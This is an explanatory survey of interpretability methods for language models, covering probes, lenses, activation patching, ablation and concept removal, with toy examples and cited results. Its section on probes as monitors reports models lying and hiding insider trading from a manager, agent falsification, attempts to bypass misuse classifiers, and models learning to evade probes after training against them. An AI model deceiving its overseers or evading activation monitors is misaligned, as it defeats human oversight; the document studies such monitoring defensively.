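# Comparing interpretability techniques: probes, logit and tuned lenses, attention analysis, sparse autoencoders and automated feature descriptions

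## What do these methods examine, and when does a description become a causal claim?

Interpretability research on language models studies the numbers a model computes between receiving a text and producing the next word. Engineers can print out every one of these numbers, but they come without labels because training sets the model's parameters automatically. Five types of tools for interpreting them are widely used: probing classifiers, lenses, attention analysis, sparse autoencoders, and descriptions written by another language model. These tools differ in their inputs and outputs, and in how far their results justify claims about why the model answered as it did.

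### The parts of a transformer

Most current large language models are decoder-only transformers, which produce text one token at a time. A token is a word or fragment of a word from a fixed vocabulary. The model looks up each input token in a table to get a vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers. This vector starts a running total at the token's position. Researchers call this total the residual stream.

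The stream then passes through a stack of layers (GPT-2 small, an early model that researchers still use often, has 12). Each layer contains an attention block followed by an MLP block. Each block computes something from the current vector and adds the result back to it. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) writes the vector after a layer as the vector before it plus the attention output plus the MLP output, in notation that omits a rescaling step. An activation is the list of numbers that the model computes at one layer for one token. The most common example is the residual stream vector between two layers.

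Attention moves information from one token position to another. An attention block has several heads working in parallel. Each head assigns weights to the current position and every earlier one, and these weights add up to 1. The head uses them to compute a weighted sum of vectors derived from those positions, which it adds to the stream. In *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024) distinguish the matrices that determine where a head takes information from and those that determine what it copies.

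The MLP (multi-layer perceptron) block works on each position separately. It multiplies the vector by a matrix, puts each resulting number through a simple nonlinear function, and multiplies by a second matrix to get back to the original length. A common textbook choice of function is ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. Each number that comes out of the nonlinear function is the activation of one neuron. The neuron adds its activation times one fixed vector to the residual stream (Shone and Dunlap, 2026, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*).

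After the last layer, a matrix called the unembedding turns the vector at the last position into a score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function then converts the logits into probabilities. Every block only adds to the stream and the unembedding is linear, so if we treat the rescaling as fixed, each logit is a sum of contributions from the original token vector, each head and each MLP block.

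### Features, polysemantic neurons and superposition

Many neurons appear to be polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated things. Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, recalls the most famous case, a neuron in an image model that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, proposed an explanation they call superposition. They treat a feature as a direction in activation space that stands for a concept, and argue that a model can store more features than it has dimensions if the directions overlap. Suppose five features share two dimensions, with their directions spaced 72 degrees apart around a circle. A feature with strength 1 then also registers at about 0.31 along each neighbouring direction. Subtracting 0.31 from every reading and applying ReLU removes these false signals and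 leaves the true one at 0.69. But if two features that are not neighbours occur together, they nearly cancel, both readings drop to zero, and the feature between them registers falsely. The arrangement therefore works well only when features are sparse, meaning seldom active. The small networks that Elhage and colleagues trained fit this pattern. When features were active all the time, the networks kept only the most important ones, at right angles, and overlapping directions appeared as the features became sparser. Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues (2026), in *A unifying framework from neural superposition to sparse interpretable codes*, consider the evidence for superposition in neural networks ample, though Cammarata and others now dispute that it explains polysemantic neurons.

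### What each method takes in and returns

A probe predicts some property from an activation, such as whether the statement being processed is true, after training on activations that a researcher has labelled. A lens converts a middle-layer activation into a ranked list of vocabulary tokens; the logit lens, the tuned lens and the Jacobian lens of 2026 use different maps to do this. Attention analysis uses the weights that a head computes to show which earlier tokens each position drew on. A sparse autoencoder converts an activation into a short list of active units, called latents, each with a strength and a direction, which together approximately rebuild the activation. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) used one to extract many interpretable features from a one-layer transformer. Automated description methods generate a label in ordinary language from the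 passages that activate a neuron or latent, or from an activation itself.

All five methods are ways of observing a model. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Large Language Model Alignment* (Naseem, 2026) therefore groups them under observation and feature discovery, separately from techniques that alter a model's computation to test causes.

### A model with three numbers

A hypothetical model small enough to work out by hand shows the difference between looking and testing. It reads a statement and answers "True" or "False". Halfway through the model, the residual stream at the last position holds three numbers, (a, b, c). Both a and b are 1 for true statements and −1 for false ones, while c varies with something unrelated to truth.

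The later layers copy a into the second coordinate, overwriting b, and set the first coordinate to zero. In a residual stream, they do this by adding (−a, a − b, 0) to (a, b, c), which gives (0, a, c). The unembedding then uses the second coordinate as the logit of "True" and its negative as the logit of "False".

| Statement | Middle state | Final state | Logit of "True" | Logit of "False" | Margin |
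|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True | (1, 1, c) | (0, 1, c) | 1 | −1 | 2 |
| False | (−1, −1, c) | (0, −1, c) | −1 | 1 | −2 |

The output margin, the logit of "True" minus that of "False", is always 2a. A margin of 2 gives "True" a probability of about 88%. In the middle layer, b tracks truth exactly as well as a does, but nothing after that layer uses b.

### Four claims of rising strength

Someone who says that a model "represents truth" in a middle layer may mean any of four things, and they need different evidence.

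The weakest claim is that truth is decodable, meaning that some trained reader can recover it from the activation. In the three-number model, this holds for both a and b. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, place such findings on the lowest rung of computer scientist Judea Pearl's ladder, which runs from association through intervention to counterfactuals. Their running example is a model's refusal of harmful requests. If the activations at some layer predict whether the model will refuse, refusal is decodable there. It doesn't follow that the layer computes refusal, because some concept in an earlier layer could be causing both the activations and the refusal.

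A stronger claim is that the model stores the property in a form that later layers read. Saurez, Lee and Har (2026), in *Why Linear Interpretability Works*, argue that a feature passing through attention heads or the unembedding has to lie along directions that stay the same across contexts, because these components read the residual stream by matrix multiplication. To test this, they trained a two-layer transformer on division in modular arithmetic and replaced its unembedding with a small nonlinear network. That network reached about 95% accuracy on validation problems, while a linear probe on the same activations reached about 20%, so the activations contained the answer in a form that the model's output stage could read but a linear probe mostly couldn't. In some training runs, the model happened to arrange the numbers in a circle, and the linear probe succeeded too. The theorem is limited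 because its definition of a feature already requires that a linear reader can recover it. It doesn't exclude information that MLP neurons assemble nonlinearly.

Another claim is that changing the property inside the model changes the output in the expected way. The model uses information that passes this test. In the three-number model, a passes and b fails, a difference that examining the middle layer alone could not reveal. If altering an activation raises the refusal rate on a set of prompts, Joshi and colleagues accept that the alteration affects refusal under the tested conditions, but not that the researcher has found *the* refusal mechanism or that the effect will carry over to new jailbreaks (prompts written to get around refusals). Whether a different activation would have made the model refuse a particular prompt it has already answered is a counterfactual question, on the top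 rung of the ladder. Answering it requires further assumptions about what stays fixed.

The hardest claim to support is that a description is correct, because a direction can change the output as expected and still have the wrong name. If every true statement in a researcher's data were also familiar, a direction labeled "truth" might be tracking familiarity, and no experiment on those data could distinguish the two. Joshi and colleagues point out that using a description to predict when a feature will be active on new text shows only an association. Steering isn't enough either, since a direction that reliably makes a model more polite may mix several concepts or work through a shortcut the model doesn't ordinarily take. Joshi and colleagues would want to see the effect transfer to other kinds of text and stay specific to the named concept.

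Published work often blurs these differences. Joshi and colleagues annotated 186 claims from 50 interpretability papers and found that about half could be read as stronger than the evidence supported. Their scoring depends on verbs such as "encodes" and "mediates", which many researchers use loosely, so the figure reflects wording more than false findings.

### Ablation, patching and steering

An intervention is a deliberate change to an activation during a run. Three forms recur throughout the field.

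Ablation removes a direction, a unit or a whole component, for instance by setting it to zero or to its average value. In the three-number model, setting a to zero reduces the margin for a true statement from 2 to 0, so the model no longer favors either answer. Setting b to zero leaves the margin at 2.

Activation patching replaces an activation with the one from a different input. In the procedure described in *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024), the researcher computes everything before the chosen component normally, sets that component to the substitute value, and runs the rest of the model from there. A finer version gives the substitute value to only one later component, while the others still receive the original. Patching the activation *a* from a false statement into a true one changes the margin from 2 to −2.

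Activation patching can test either sufficiency or necessity, depending on which way activations are copied. The practical guide *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) recommends patching over ablation in most situations. It starts from a clean prompt, which produces the behaviour of interest, and a corrupted prompt, which doesn't. Copying activations from the clean run into the corrupted run tests whether they are sufficient to restore the behaviour, and copying in the other direction tests whether they were necessary to maintain it. The results can differ when a model has two routes to the same answer, because each route may be sufficient without being necessary. Joshi and colleagues endorse running both tests but treat necessity as a counterfactual claim about a particular input, which an average over prompts can't fully establish. The guide also advises measuring effects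 in logits, where they mostly add up, because probabilities exaggerate changes near a threshold.

Steering adds a chosen direction to an activation to push behaviour one way. Adding 0.5 to a raises the margin by 1 for every statement. This shows that the direction can be used to control the answer, but not that the model normally uses it to produce the answer.

### When an intervention removes too much

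Removing a feature can delete more than the researcher intended, partly because features overlap. In the circle of five features, deleting one direction also deletes the part of each neighbour that lies along it. The removal method can also cause damage. Iterative nullspace projection (INLP) trains a linear classifier to find the concept, deletes the direction it used, and repeats until classifiers fail. *LEACE* (2023), which introduced a method of the same name that changes activations less, reports that INLP damages useful parts of the activation unrelated to the concept, so badly that applying it at several layers makes a transformer output gibberish.

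A fall in performance after such a removal may therefore have little to do with the concept. The standard check is to delete random directions as well and compare the effects. In *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (2025), random deletions hurt the main task more than INLP did in two of three cases, so there was no basis for attributing the loss in those cases to the missing concept. Random deletions never hurt the task more than LEACE or a simpler method called mean projection did. *MANCE* (2026) builds the check into its score by comparing how much of the erased concept a newly trained nonlinear probe can still recover after each method, under a fixed limit on harm to control concepts.

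### When an intervention creates an unnatural state

Patching a alone from a false statement into a true one gives the middle state (−1, 1, c). No statement produces that state, because a and b always agree. The mismatch is harmless here because nothing uses b. But if a neuron in a later layer responded only when a and b disagreed, the patch would activate it, and its effect would mix with the one the researcher wanted to measure.

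Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) show in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* that such states are common across several standard techniques. They also prove that swapping single coordinates between natural activations must eventually produce them for almost any shape the natural activations can form. They call a divergence "pernicious" when it activates a hidden pathway, meaning one that is inactive on natural inputs. In their example, three ReLU units feed a score, and a positive score means class A. The third unit computes h1 + h2 − h3 − h4 from a state of four numbers, which is zero or negative for every natural input, so the unit stays off. A researcher then takes the class-B state (0, 0, 1, 0) and adds the difference between the average A state and the average B state, (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5). The model classifies the new state, (0.5, 0.5,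 1, −0.5), as A, as the researcher hoped. But the entire score of 0.5 comes from the third unit, while the first two, which produce the score for real members of class A, are both at zero. If the researcher moves the altered state to the nearest point between the two natural A states, the score falls to zero and the model no longer classifies it as A.

Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, studied this problem in language models by planting hidden pathways in four models of up to 7 billion parameters, so that they knew which successful interventions depended on those pathways. They ran 1.4 million interventions and found that measures of how far an altered activation lies from natural ones did not reliably identify the wrong-mechanism successes. On a task of choosing between "he" and "she", the distance to the nearest natural activation did worse than guessing, scoring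 0.21 to 0.46 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The software library *reward-lens* (2026), built for interpreting the models that score answers during training, uses a measure of this kind to flag patched activations.

Their own test holds every later neuron within the range seen in natural runs with the same answer, and measures how much of the decision remains. The test worked well when a planted pathway pushed individual neurons out of their usual range, but poorly when only the combination of their values was unusual.

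Trained interventions were by far the most vulnerable. On the pronoun task, 81 to 100% of the successes of distributed alignment search, a method that learns which part of an activation to swap to produce a desired answer, depended on the more visible kind of planted pathway. In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8% of successful interventions relied on neurons outside their natural range. In unmodified Qwen2.5-7B, however, when Liu and Chen prevented the search from using the directions most likely to carry the real signal, it could still change the model's choice between singular and plural verbs, and about 30% of those successes depended on abnormal activity in later layers.

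## How does a probing classifier work, and what does high accuracy show?

A probing classifier, or probe, is a simple classifier that predicts a property of a text from a model's activations. To train one, a researcher gathers texts labelled with the property, such as statements marked true or false. The researcher runs each text through the model, whose parameters stay fixed, and records the activation at one layer, often at the last token. The researcher then trains the probe to predict the labels from these activations and measures its accuracy on texts held back from training.

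For a yes-or-no property, the usual classifier is logistic regression. It computes a probability

p = σ(w · h + k), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

Here h is the activation, w is a list of weights of the same length, and k is a constant. The product w · h multiplies each number in the activation by its weight and adds the results, so the probe measures how far the activation lies along one direction. Training adjusts w and k until p is close to 1 for positive examples and close to 0 for negative ones.

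In the three-number model, weights of (1, 1, 0) with k = 0 give every true statement a score of 2 and every false one a score of −2. These scores correspond to probabilities of about 88% and 12%, and the probe classifies every statement correctly. But weights of (2, 0, 0), which use only a, and (0, 2, 0), which use only b, give exactly the same predictions. Many researchers add a penalty on the sum of squared weights, which would favour (1, 1, 0) because its sum is 2 instead of 4. The resulting probe uses a and b equally, although the later layers ignore b.

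Alain and Bengio introduced the method under this name in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (2016). They compared probes to thermometers because a probe takes a measurement without influencing the network. They studied image classifiers, including ResNet-50. Probes trained to predict a photograph's category had an error rate of 99% on the raw image and 31% after ResNet-50's last block, and the error fell at almost every block in between.

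### Did the probe learn the task by itself?

A probe can score high for reasons unrelated to what the model has learned. If 90% of the statements in a dataset are true, a probe that always answers "true" is 90% accurate. Probes on untrained networks can also do well. Alain and Bengio found that passing images of handwritten digits through layers with random weights cut the probe's error from 8% to 2%. A probe with many parameters may also learn to solve the task itself, even if the model has not.

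Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, devised a check for this last problem. They probed ELMo, a language model from before transformers became dominant, for the part of speech of each word, using a standard set of 45 tags. For the control task, they gave each word in the vocabulary a random tag that stayed the same in every sentence, so "cat" might always be tagged as an adverb. ELMo could not have computed these invented tags, so a probe could get them right only by recognising each word and memorising its tag. Hewitt and Liang defined selectivity as the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on the control task.

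| Probe | Real tags (%) | Random tags (%) | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Two hidden layers, 1,000 units each | 97.3 | 93.2 | 4.2 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The larger probes gained 0.1 points on the real tags but could memorise random ones almost as well. Shrinking the hidden layer to 10 units restored much of the selectivity with almost no loss of accuracy. Dropout, which randomly switches off units during training and was the most popular way to constrain probes, did not reliably improve selectivity.

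Ranking layers by selectivity instead of accuracy can also reverse their order. A linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but selectivity was higher on the second (31.4 against 26.0). The first layer may make it easier to identify the word, which is a strong clue to its part of speech.

A control task is useful only if it contains the shortcut the researcher is worried about. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), probes predict which activations from a model's written reasoning will work when patched in. Activations from early in the reasoning work more often, so a probe could score well by detecting position alone. One control therefore shuffles the labels among activations at the same position. The study measures performance by AUROC, the chance that a probe scores a random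 positive example above a random negative one (0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect). The real probes beat these controls by an average of 0.284 on Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 on Qwen 2.5 7B.

A probe can have high selectivity without detecting the target property, because randomizing the labels for the control removes accidental correlations as well as real ones. If true statements in a dataset happened to be longer, a probe that detected length would still beat its control by a wide margin. The review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) therefore goes too far in taking high selectivity to mean that the representation "genuinely encodes the target property".

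### The information was already in the text

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, raised a more basic objection. They treat probing as an estimate of mutual information,

I(T; R) = H(T) − H(T | R),

where H(T) is the uncertainty about a property T before anyone sees the activation R, and H(T | R) is the uncertainty that remains afterwards. A probe's average prediction loss can never fall below H(T | R). Subtracting that loss from H(T) therefore gives a lower bound on the information in the activation, and a better probe gives a tighter bound. On this view, researchers should always use the most accurate probe they can train, however large. Pimentel and colleagues also see no reason to penalise memorisation, which is part of knowing a language.

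They then argue against probing itself. A model computes its activations from the sentence, so the activations can't contain information about T that the sentence lacks. If no two sentences produce the same activations, one could in principle reconstruct the sentence from its activations, so the two contain exactly the same amount of information about any property of the sentence. A perfect probe would therefore measure how much information a sentence contains about, say, its grammar, and we would learn nothing about the model from it.

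Pimentel and colleagues compared BERT, a transformer that reads words in context, with fastText, which gives each word one fixed vector. In theory, BERT's activations should contain at least as much information about parts of speech as fixed word vectors do. In practice, the estimates were higher for BERT in only five of eleven languages. The researchers attribute the shortfalls to limited training data, from which the probes could not learn to extract all the information in BERT's activations.

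The standard reply to the objection is that what matters is how easily the information can be extracted, which a network can change from layer to layer. Alain and Bengio made this point in 2016 by printing a photograph of a lion next to the raw code of an image file. The code contains more information, but only the photograph would let a person recognize the danger in time. In language models, the reply has a concrete basis because information that a linear probe can extract is at least in a form that attention heads and the unembedding can read. Pimentel and colleagues accepted that ease of extraction is worth studying, but pointed out that researchers had hardly begun to define it.

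### Measuring the effort

Voita and Titov (2020) proposed such a definition in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*. They imagine a sender who has the activations and their labels, and a receiver who has only the activations, and they measure how many bits the sender needs to transmit the labels. If both sides share a probe that gives the correct label probability p, sending that label takes −log₂ p bits, which is zero when p is 1 and one when p is 1/2. But the receiver doesn't have the probe at the start, so the total must also include the bits needed to communicate the probe.

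Voita and Titov calculate this total in two ways. A variational code charges directly for the probe's weights, with a discount for weights that don't need to be precise. An online code never sends the weights. The sender transmits a small block of labels without a probe, both sides train the same probe on that block, and they use it to encode the next, larger block. They then retrain on everything sent so far and continue. The length is

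L = t₁ log₂ K − Σ log₂ pᵢ(labels in the next block, given their activations),

where t₁ is the number of labels in the first block, K is the number of possible labels, and pᵢ is the probe after training on the first i blocks. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) describes the same procedure as adding up the surprise at each new label before learning from it.

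For 100 statements in the three-number model, half of them true, encoding the first 10 labels takes 10 bits. If the probe has by then learned the weights (1, 1, 0), it gives each remaining label a probability of 88%, so each takes 0.18 bits and the total is about 26.5 bits. If the labels came from coin tosses, no probe could bring the expected total below 100 bits.

On ELMo's lowest layer, which holds word vectors without context, probes were often more accurate on random tags than on real ones. A probe with two hidden layers predicted 96.3% of Hewitt and Liang's random tags correctly and 93.7% of the real part-of-speech tags. The description length under the online code was 302 kilobits for the random tags and 173 for the real ones. Accuracy ranked the two tasks wrongly for eight of the ten probe designs tested on this layer, while description length ranked them correctly for all ten. The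 variational code, which prunes unneeded units during training, also produced much smaller probes for the real task.

Description length also separates trained from untrained networks more clearly than accuracy does. Voita and Titov replaced the weights above ELMo's word vectors with random ones. Accuracy on parts of speech fell only from 97.8% to 95.7%, but the online code grew from 192 to 294 kilobits. Description length can't identify the property that the probe has found, because a crude cue that happens to match the labels is also easy to extract and gives a short code.

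### Probes that find the wrong property

In *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode*, Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026) showed how easily a probe's high accuracy can mislead. They asked whether Qwen3-14B has separate internal representations for deduction, induction and abduction (inference to the best explanation). Following common practice, they took 250 questions of each kind from three different benchmarks. At layer 32 of 40, a linear probe identified the kind of reasoning with 100% accuracy. But because each kind came from its own benchmark, a probe that merely recognised the benchmark would have scored the same. For instance, the abductive questions had two answer choices, while the others had four.

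Sahoo and colleagues then used regression to subtract from the activations whatever they could predict from the benchmark, the number of options and the length of the response. Accuracy fell to about 33.5%, roughly chance. This drop is weaker evidence than it seems that the probe had relied on format. Each kind of reasoning came from its own benchmark, so subtracting the effect of the benchmark also subtracts the average difference between the kinds of reasoning, whatever its cause. Sahoo and colleagues acknowledge that the step may have removed genuine signal, and they did not try subtracting only the effects of option count and length. Their experiment shows that the perfect score was uninformative, but it doesn't establish the claim in their title that the probe detected format and not reasoning. Testing that claim would require all three kinds of reasoning in the same format.

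A test on new data can expose a bad probe even if nobody has guessed the confound in advance. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *False Sense of Security*, trained probes to separate harmful requests from harmless ones in seven models. Accuracy was above 98% on held-out examples from the training datasets but dropped sharply on unfamiliar datasets. The accuracy of a probe on Llama-3.1-70B fell from 99.6% to 13.0% on HarmBench, which contains only harmful requests, so it missed 87% of them.

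Wang and colleagues then tested what the probes had learned. They had GPT-4o rewrite harmful requests as harmless ones with the same grammar, turning "How to make a bomb" into "How to make a bread". A probe on Llama-3.1-8B wrongly flagged about 79% of the rewritten requests from one dataset. After GPT-4o rephrased these harmless requests, the error rate dropped to 4%. The probes also reacted to alarming words, flagging 40 to 80% of a set of innocent questions such as how to kill a Python process (stop a running program). Much of the problem comes from the training data, in which harmful and harmless requests came from different collections with different phrasing. A simple word-counting classifier reached 84 to 100% accuracy on the same data. The activations may well contain a better signal of harm, but the training did not require a probe to find it.

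Truth probes face a similar problem when every training prompt asks for the true answer. Suppose that b in the three-number model tracked the answer the prompt asks for. As long as prompts ask for the truth, a and b agree and every probe behaves as before. When a prompt asks for a lie, a and b take opposite signs. Weights of (2, 0, 0) still classify every statement correctly, (0, 2, 0) gets every one wrong, and (1, 1, 0) always gives zero. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) reports this ambiguity in language models. Two probes were both perfect on held-out examples like the training data, but had AUROCs of 0.080 and 0.986 on the same trials with a rival answer. A probe that scores far below 0.5 on such trials may be tracking the prescribed answer almost perfectly, so the low score doesn't show that the model no longer represents the truth.

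### Probes as monitors

A probe can reliably warn a company that its model is being misused, even if the model doesn't use the direction that the probe reads. Probes suit this job because they reuse activations that the model already computes. The relevant measures are recall (the share of cases of misuse that the probe catches) and the false-positive rate (the share of harmless cases that it flags).

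A probe that detects harmful exchanges needs a very low false-positive rate when those exchanges are rare. Suppose one exchange in 10,000 is harmful. Out of a million exchanges, a probe with 95% recall and a 1% false-positive rate would catch 95 of the 100 harmful ones but also flag about 10,000 harmless ones, so fewer than 1% of the flagged exchanges would be harmful.

In *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes*, Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) tested whether a probe could detect when a model is lying. They trained it on pairs of examples in which the user told Llama-3.3-70B to pretend to be an honest person in one and a dishonest person in the other, with the same true statement following both instructions. They then applied the probe to more realistic situations, including one where the model trades on inside information and hides this from its manager. AUROCs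 ranged from 0.96 to 0.999. At a threshold that flagged 1% of ordinary chat responses, the probe caught 95 to 99% of deceptive responses.

Recall at that threshold fell to almost zero on the insider-trading tests when the probe used activations from two layers later. The probe also often flagged honest answers in situations where lying would have been useful, so it was probably responding partly to the topic of deception. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues judged the performance insufficient for a robust defence.

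Later work on deception probes has been no more reassuring. *AgentDecept* (2026) tested a probe for falsification by AI agents that use tools. The probe's AUROC was 0.979, but it detected only 56.8% of cases at a 2% false-positive rate and 18.9% at 1%. AUROC averages over all thresholds, including many that are unusable in practice. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) compared 2,000 deception probes and traced 70.6% of the variance in their performance to the design of the system prompt, the standing instructions that precede a conversation. Choosing the best single probe raised the AUROC by 0.032, and matching probes to types of deception raised it by 0.108, but the second figure comes from picking the best match after seeing the results.

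Companies nevertheless use probes to detect misuse, where examples are easier to collect. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes research at Google DeepMind that led to probes in the public versions of Gemini. The probes screen for requests to help with cyberattacks. Kramár and colleagues trained most of them on short prompts and tested them on prompts of up to about a million tokens. The tests also differed from the training data in other ways.

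| Classifier | Ordinary short prompts flagged | Long harmless prompts flagged | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Disguised attacks missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, average over all tokens | 1.05% | 0.5% | 13.69% | 99.13% | 47.56% |
| Attention probe, highest-scoring 10-token window | 0.7% | 1.23% | 8.58% | 3.03% | 42.46% |
| Attention-trained probe, highest-scoring single tokens | 1.88% | 43.97% | 8.35% | 0.0% | 3.94% |
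| Gemini 2.5 Flash reading the prompt | 0.3% | 0.7% | 8.58% | 6.06% | 20.65% |

The linear probe failed on long prompts because it averages its scores over all tokens. If 100 tokens of a harmful request score 10 each and the other 899,900 tokens score −1, the average is still about −1. Using only the highest-scoring tokens solves this but gives a long harmless prompt many chances to trigger a false alarm. The 10-token window is a compromise between these two methods. It worked nearly as well as a probe trained on long prompts, which cost 22 times as much, but the window still missed 42% of attacks that another model had disguised as stories.

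Most deployed systems limit false positives by relying on the probe alone only in clear cases. Kramár and colleagues sent the most uncertain 8% of cases to Gemini 2.5 Flash and got a lower error rate than with either classifier alone, though the margins of error were wide. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) used a linear probe to screen every exchange for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A second stage, combining a probe with a separate language model, examines the exchanges flagged by the first. On real traffic, the whole system flagged 0.05% of exchanges, compared with 0.38% for its predecessor. In more than 1,700 hours of attempts to bypass the system, no tester found a single technique that extracted detailed answers to all eight forbidden questions.

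In *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026) describe a more capable probe, built at Reflection AI for the company's Beam model. It has about 350,000 parameters and keeps a running memory of the conversation. They trained it on more than a million labelled passages from conversations with AI agents, so that it could tell a harmful request from the model's refusal of it. The probe caught 93.1% of harmful passages, compared with 72.7% for a monitor that used the language model Kimi K3 to read the text. Both thresholds allowed false alarms on up to 5% of harmless conversations in a deliberately difficult set, a much looser standard than Anthropic's. In replays of recorded attacks on Beam, the probe cut the estimated success rate from 8.27% to 0.56%, but attackers in a replay can't adjust to the new defence.

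A monitor can also fail because the model has changed. *The Truth Was Never Gone* cites an experiment in which further reinforcement learning lowered the mean AUROC of deception probes on new subjects to 0.376 across four models, even though the training never involved the probes. Training a model against a probe can also make the probe unreliable, because the model may learn to behave as badly as before while producing activations that the probe misses.

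## Does the model use the information that a probe finds?

In the three-number model, the probe with the smallest weights adds a and b, so it scores true statements at 2 and false ones at −2. The later layers use only a. Changing one number at a time shows which numbers affect the probe's score and which affect the model's output.

| Middle state of a true statement | Probe score | Output margin |
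|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 2 | 2 |
| a set to zero | 1 | 0 |
| b set to zero | 1 | 2 |
| Both set to zero | 0 | 0 |

When a is set to zero, the model no longer favours either answer, but the probe still classifies every statement correctly because b alone gives its score the right sign. Setting b to zero halves the probe's score and leaves the model's output unchanged. The probe's weights and accuracy don't show that the output depends on a but not on b.

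### Amnesic probing

Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, turned this kind of test into a general procedure. If a property helps a model with its task, removing the property from the activations should make the model worse at that task. They tried this on BERT's word predictions with six linguistic properties, including parts of speech and phrase boundaries.

To remove a property, they used INLP, which repeatedly trains a linear classifier and deletes the direction w it relies on. Each deletion replaces an activation h with

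h − (w · h / w · w) w.

Elazar and colleagues repeated the deletion until a new classifier did hardly better than always guessing the most common label. A single deletion can miss information that the model uses. In the three-number model, a classifier with weights (0, 2, 0) finds only b. Deleting b leaves the margin at 2, so a researcher who stopped there would wrongly conclude that the model doesn't use truth. The next classifier finds a, and deleting a brings the margin to zero.

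As a control, Elazar and colleagues also deleted equal numbers of random directions. The results below are for BERT's last layer, with the word to be predicted visible in the input. With no directions deleted, BERT got 94% of the words right.

| Property | Probe accuracy (%) | Directions deleted | Words right after random deletion (%) | Words right after removing the property (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
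| Grammatical relation | 76.0 | 738 | 12.3 | 7.1 |
| Part of speech, 45 tags | 89.5 | 585 | 56.5 | 12.3 |
| Part of speech, 12 tags | 92.3 | 264 | 89.7 | 61.9 |
| Named entity | 93.5 | 133 | 92.6 | 83.1 |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1 | 36 | 93.8 | 94.2 |
| End of a phrase | 83.1 | 22 | 93.9 | 94.3 |

A probe identified the start of a phrase with 85% accuracy, against 59% for guessing, but removing that information slightly improved BERT's predictions. Grammatical relations were the hardest property to decode, and removing them harmed its predictions most. Elazar and colleagues found no correlation between probe accuracy and importance to the task (p = 0.871). With only six properties, though, the test could reliably detect only a very strong correlation, and the drops in performance are hard to compare because the number of deleted directions varies widely. The result for phrase boundaries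 is better evidence because it shows directly that BERT's output layer does not always use a property that a probe can detect accurately.

BERT may still have used phrase boundaries earlier on. When Elazar and colleagues hid the target word and deleted information about the boundaries from one layer at a time, the deletions did the most harm in the middle layers, but even there the effect was small. Parts of speech mattered most around layer 3 and at layer 12, the last layer. Probes could read them accurately only towards the end of the network, so a search for the layer with the best probe would have missed layer 3.

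The errors also match the property that was removed. Without part-of-speech information, BERT's accuracy on hidden conjunctions fell from 78% to 4%, while its accuracy on nouns fell only from 43% to 34%. In some sentences it replaced "and" with "rotate" and "of" with "say".

### Information that training never required

In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) showed that a network can compute information it doesn't use, as a by-product of training. They trained small pre-transformer networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another. In one version of the training data, every sentence was in the past tense, so tense could not help with the task. A probe of the network trained on this data could still tell past from present in new sentences with 82.8% accuracy, compared with 82.9% for a network trained on the same number of ordinary sentence pairs.

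Much of the information came from the pretrained word vectors that the networks started with. When the networks started from random vectors instead, the accuracy fell to between 61% and 64%, compared with 50% for guessing. Even then, varying the tense of the training sentences made almost no difference.

Ravichander and colleagues then built an artificial task in which the answer depended only on the first letters of two strings. They inserted the letter c at random into half of the strings. The letter didn't affect the answer, but a probe could detect it with accuracy well above chance. It was harder to detect in networks with lower-dimensional activations, which suggests that networks with spare capacity retain irrelevant details. These experiments show that incidental encoding exists, but they don't measure how common it is in large language models.

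### Completeness and selectivity

A removal experiment supports a conclusion only if the removal worked. *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?* (Canby, Davies and colleagues, 2024) sets two requirements. An intervention is complete if it fully removes or changes the target property, and selective if it leaves other properties alone. (Hewitt and Liang use "selectivity" for an unrelated measure based on control tasks.) An incomplete removal can make a used property look unused, and an unselective one can make an unused property look used.

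INLP removes more than the property it targets. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* reran half of the BERT experiments and found that, with the target word hidden, removing grammatical relations by INLP destroyed 425 of 760 independent dimensions. Mean projection destroyed 33. For each label, it deletes the direction that points from the average of all other words to the average of the words with that label. With the target word visible, BERT still got 65% of words right after mean projection removed the 45 part-of-speech tags, compared with the 12% that Elazar and colleagues had reported using INLP. Random deletions of the same size as mean projection's left it at 94%. For grammatical relations, the figure was 79% instead of 7%. BERT does use both properties, but most of the original drop in accuracy came from INLP removing other information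 as well.

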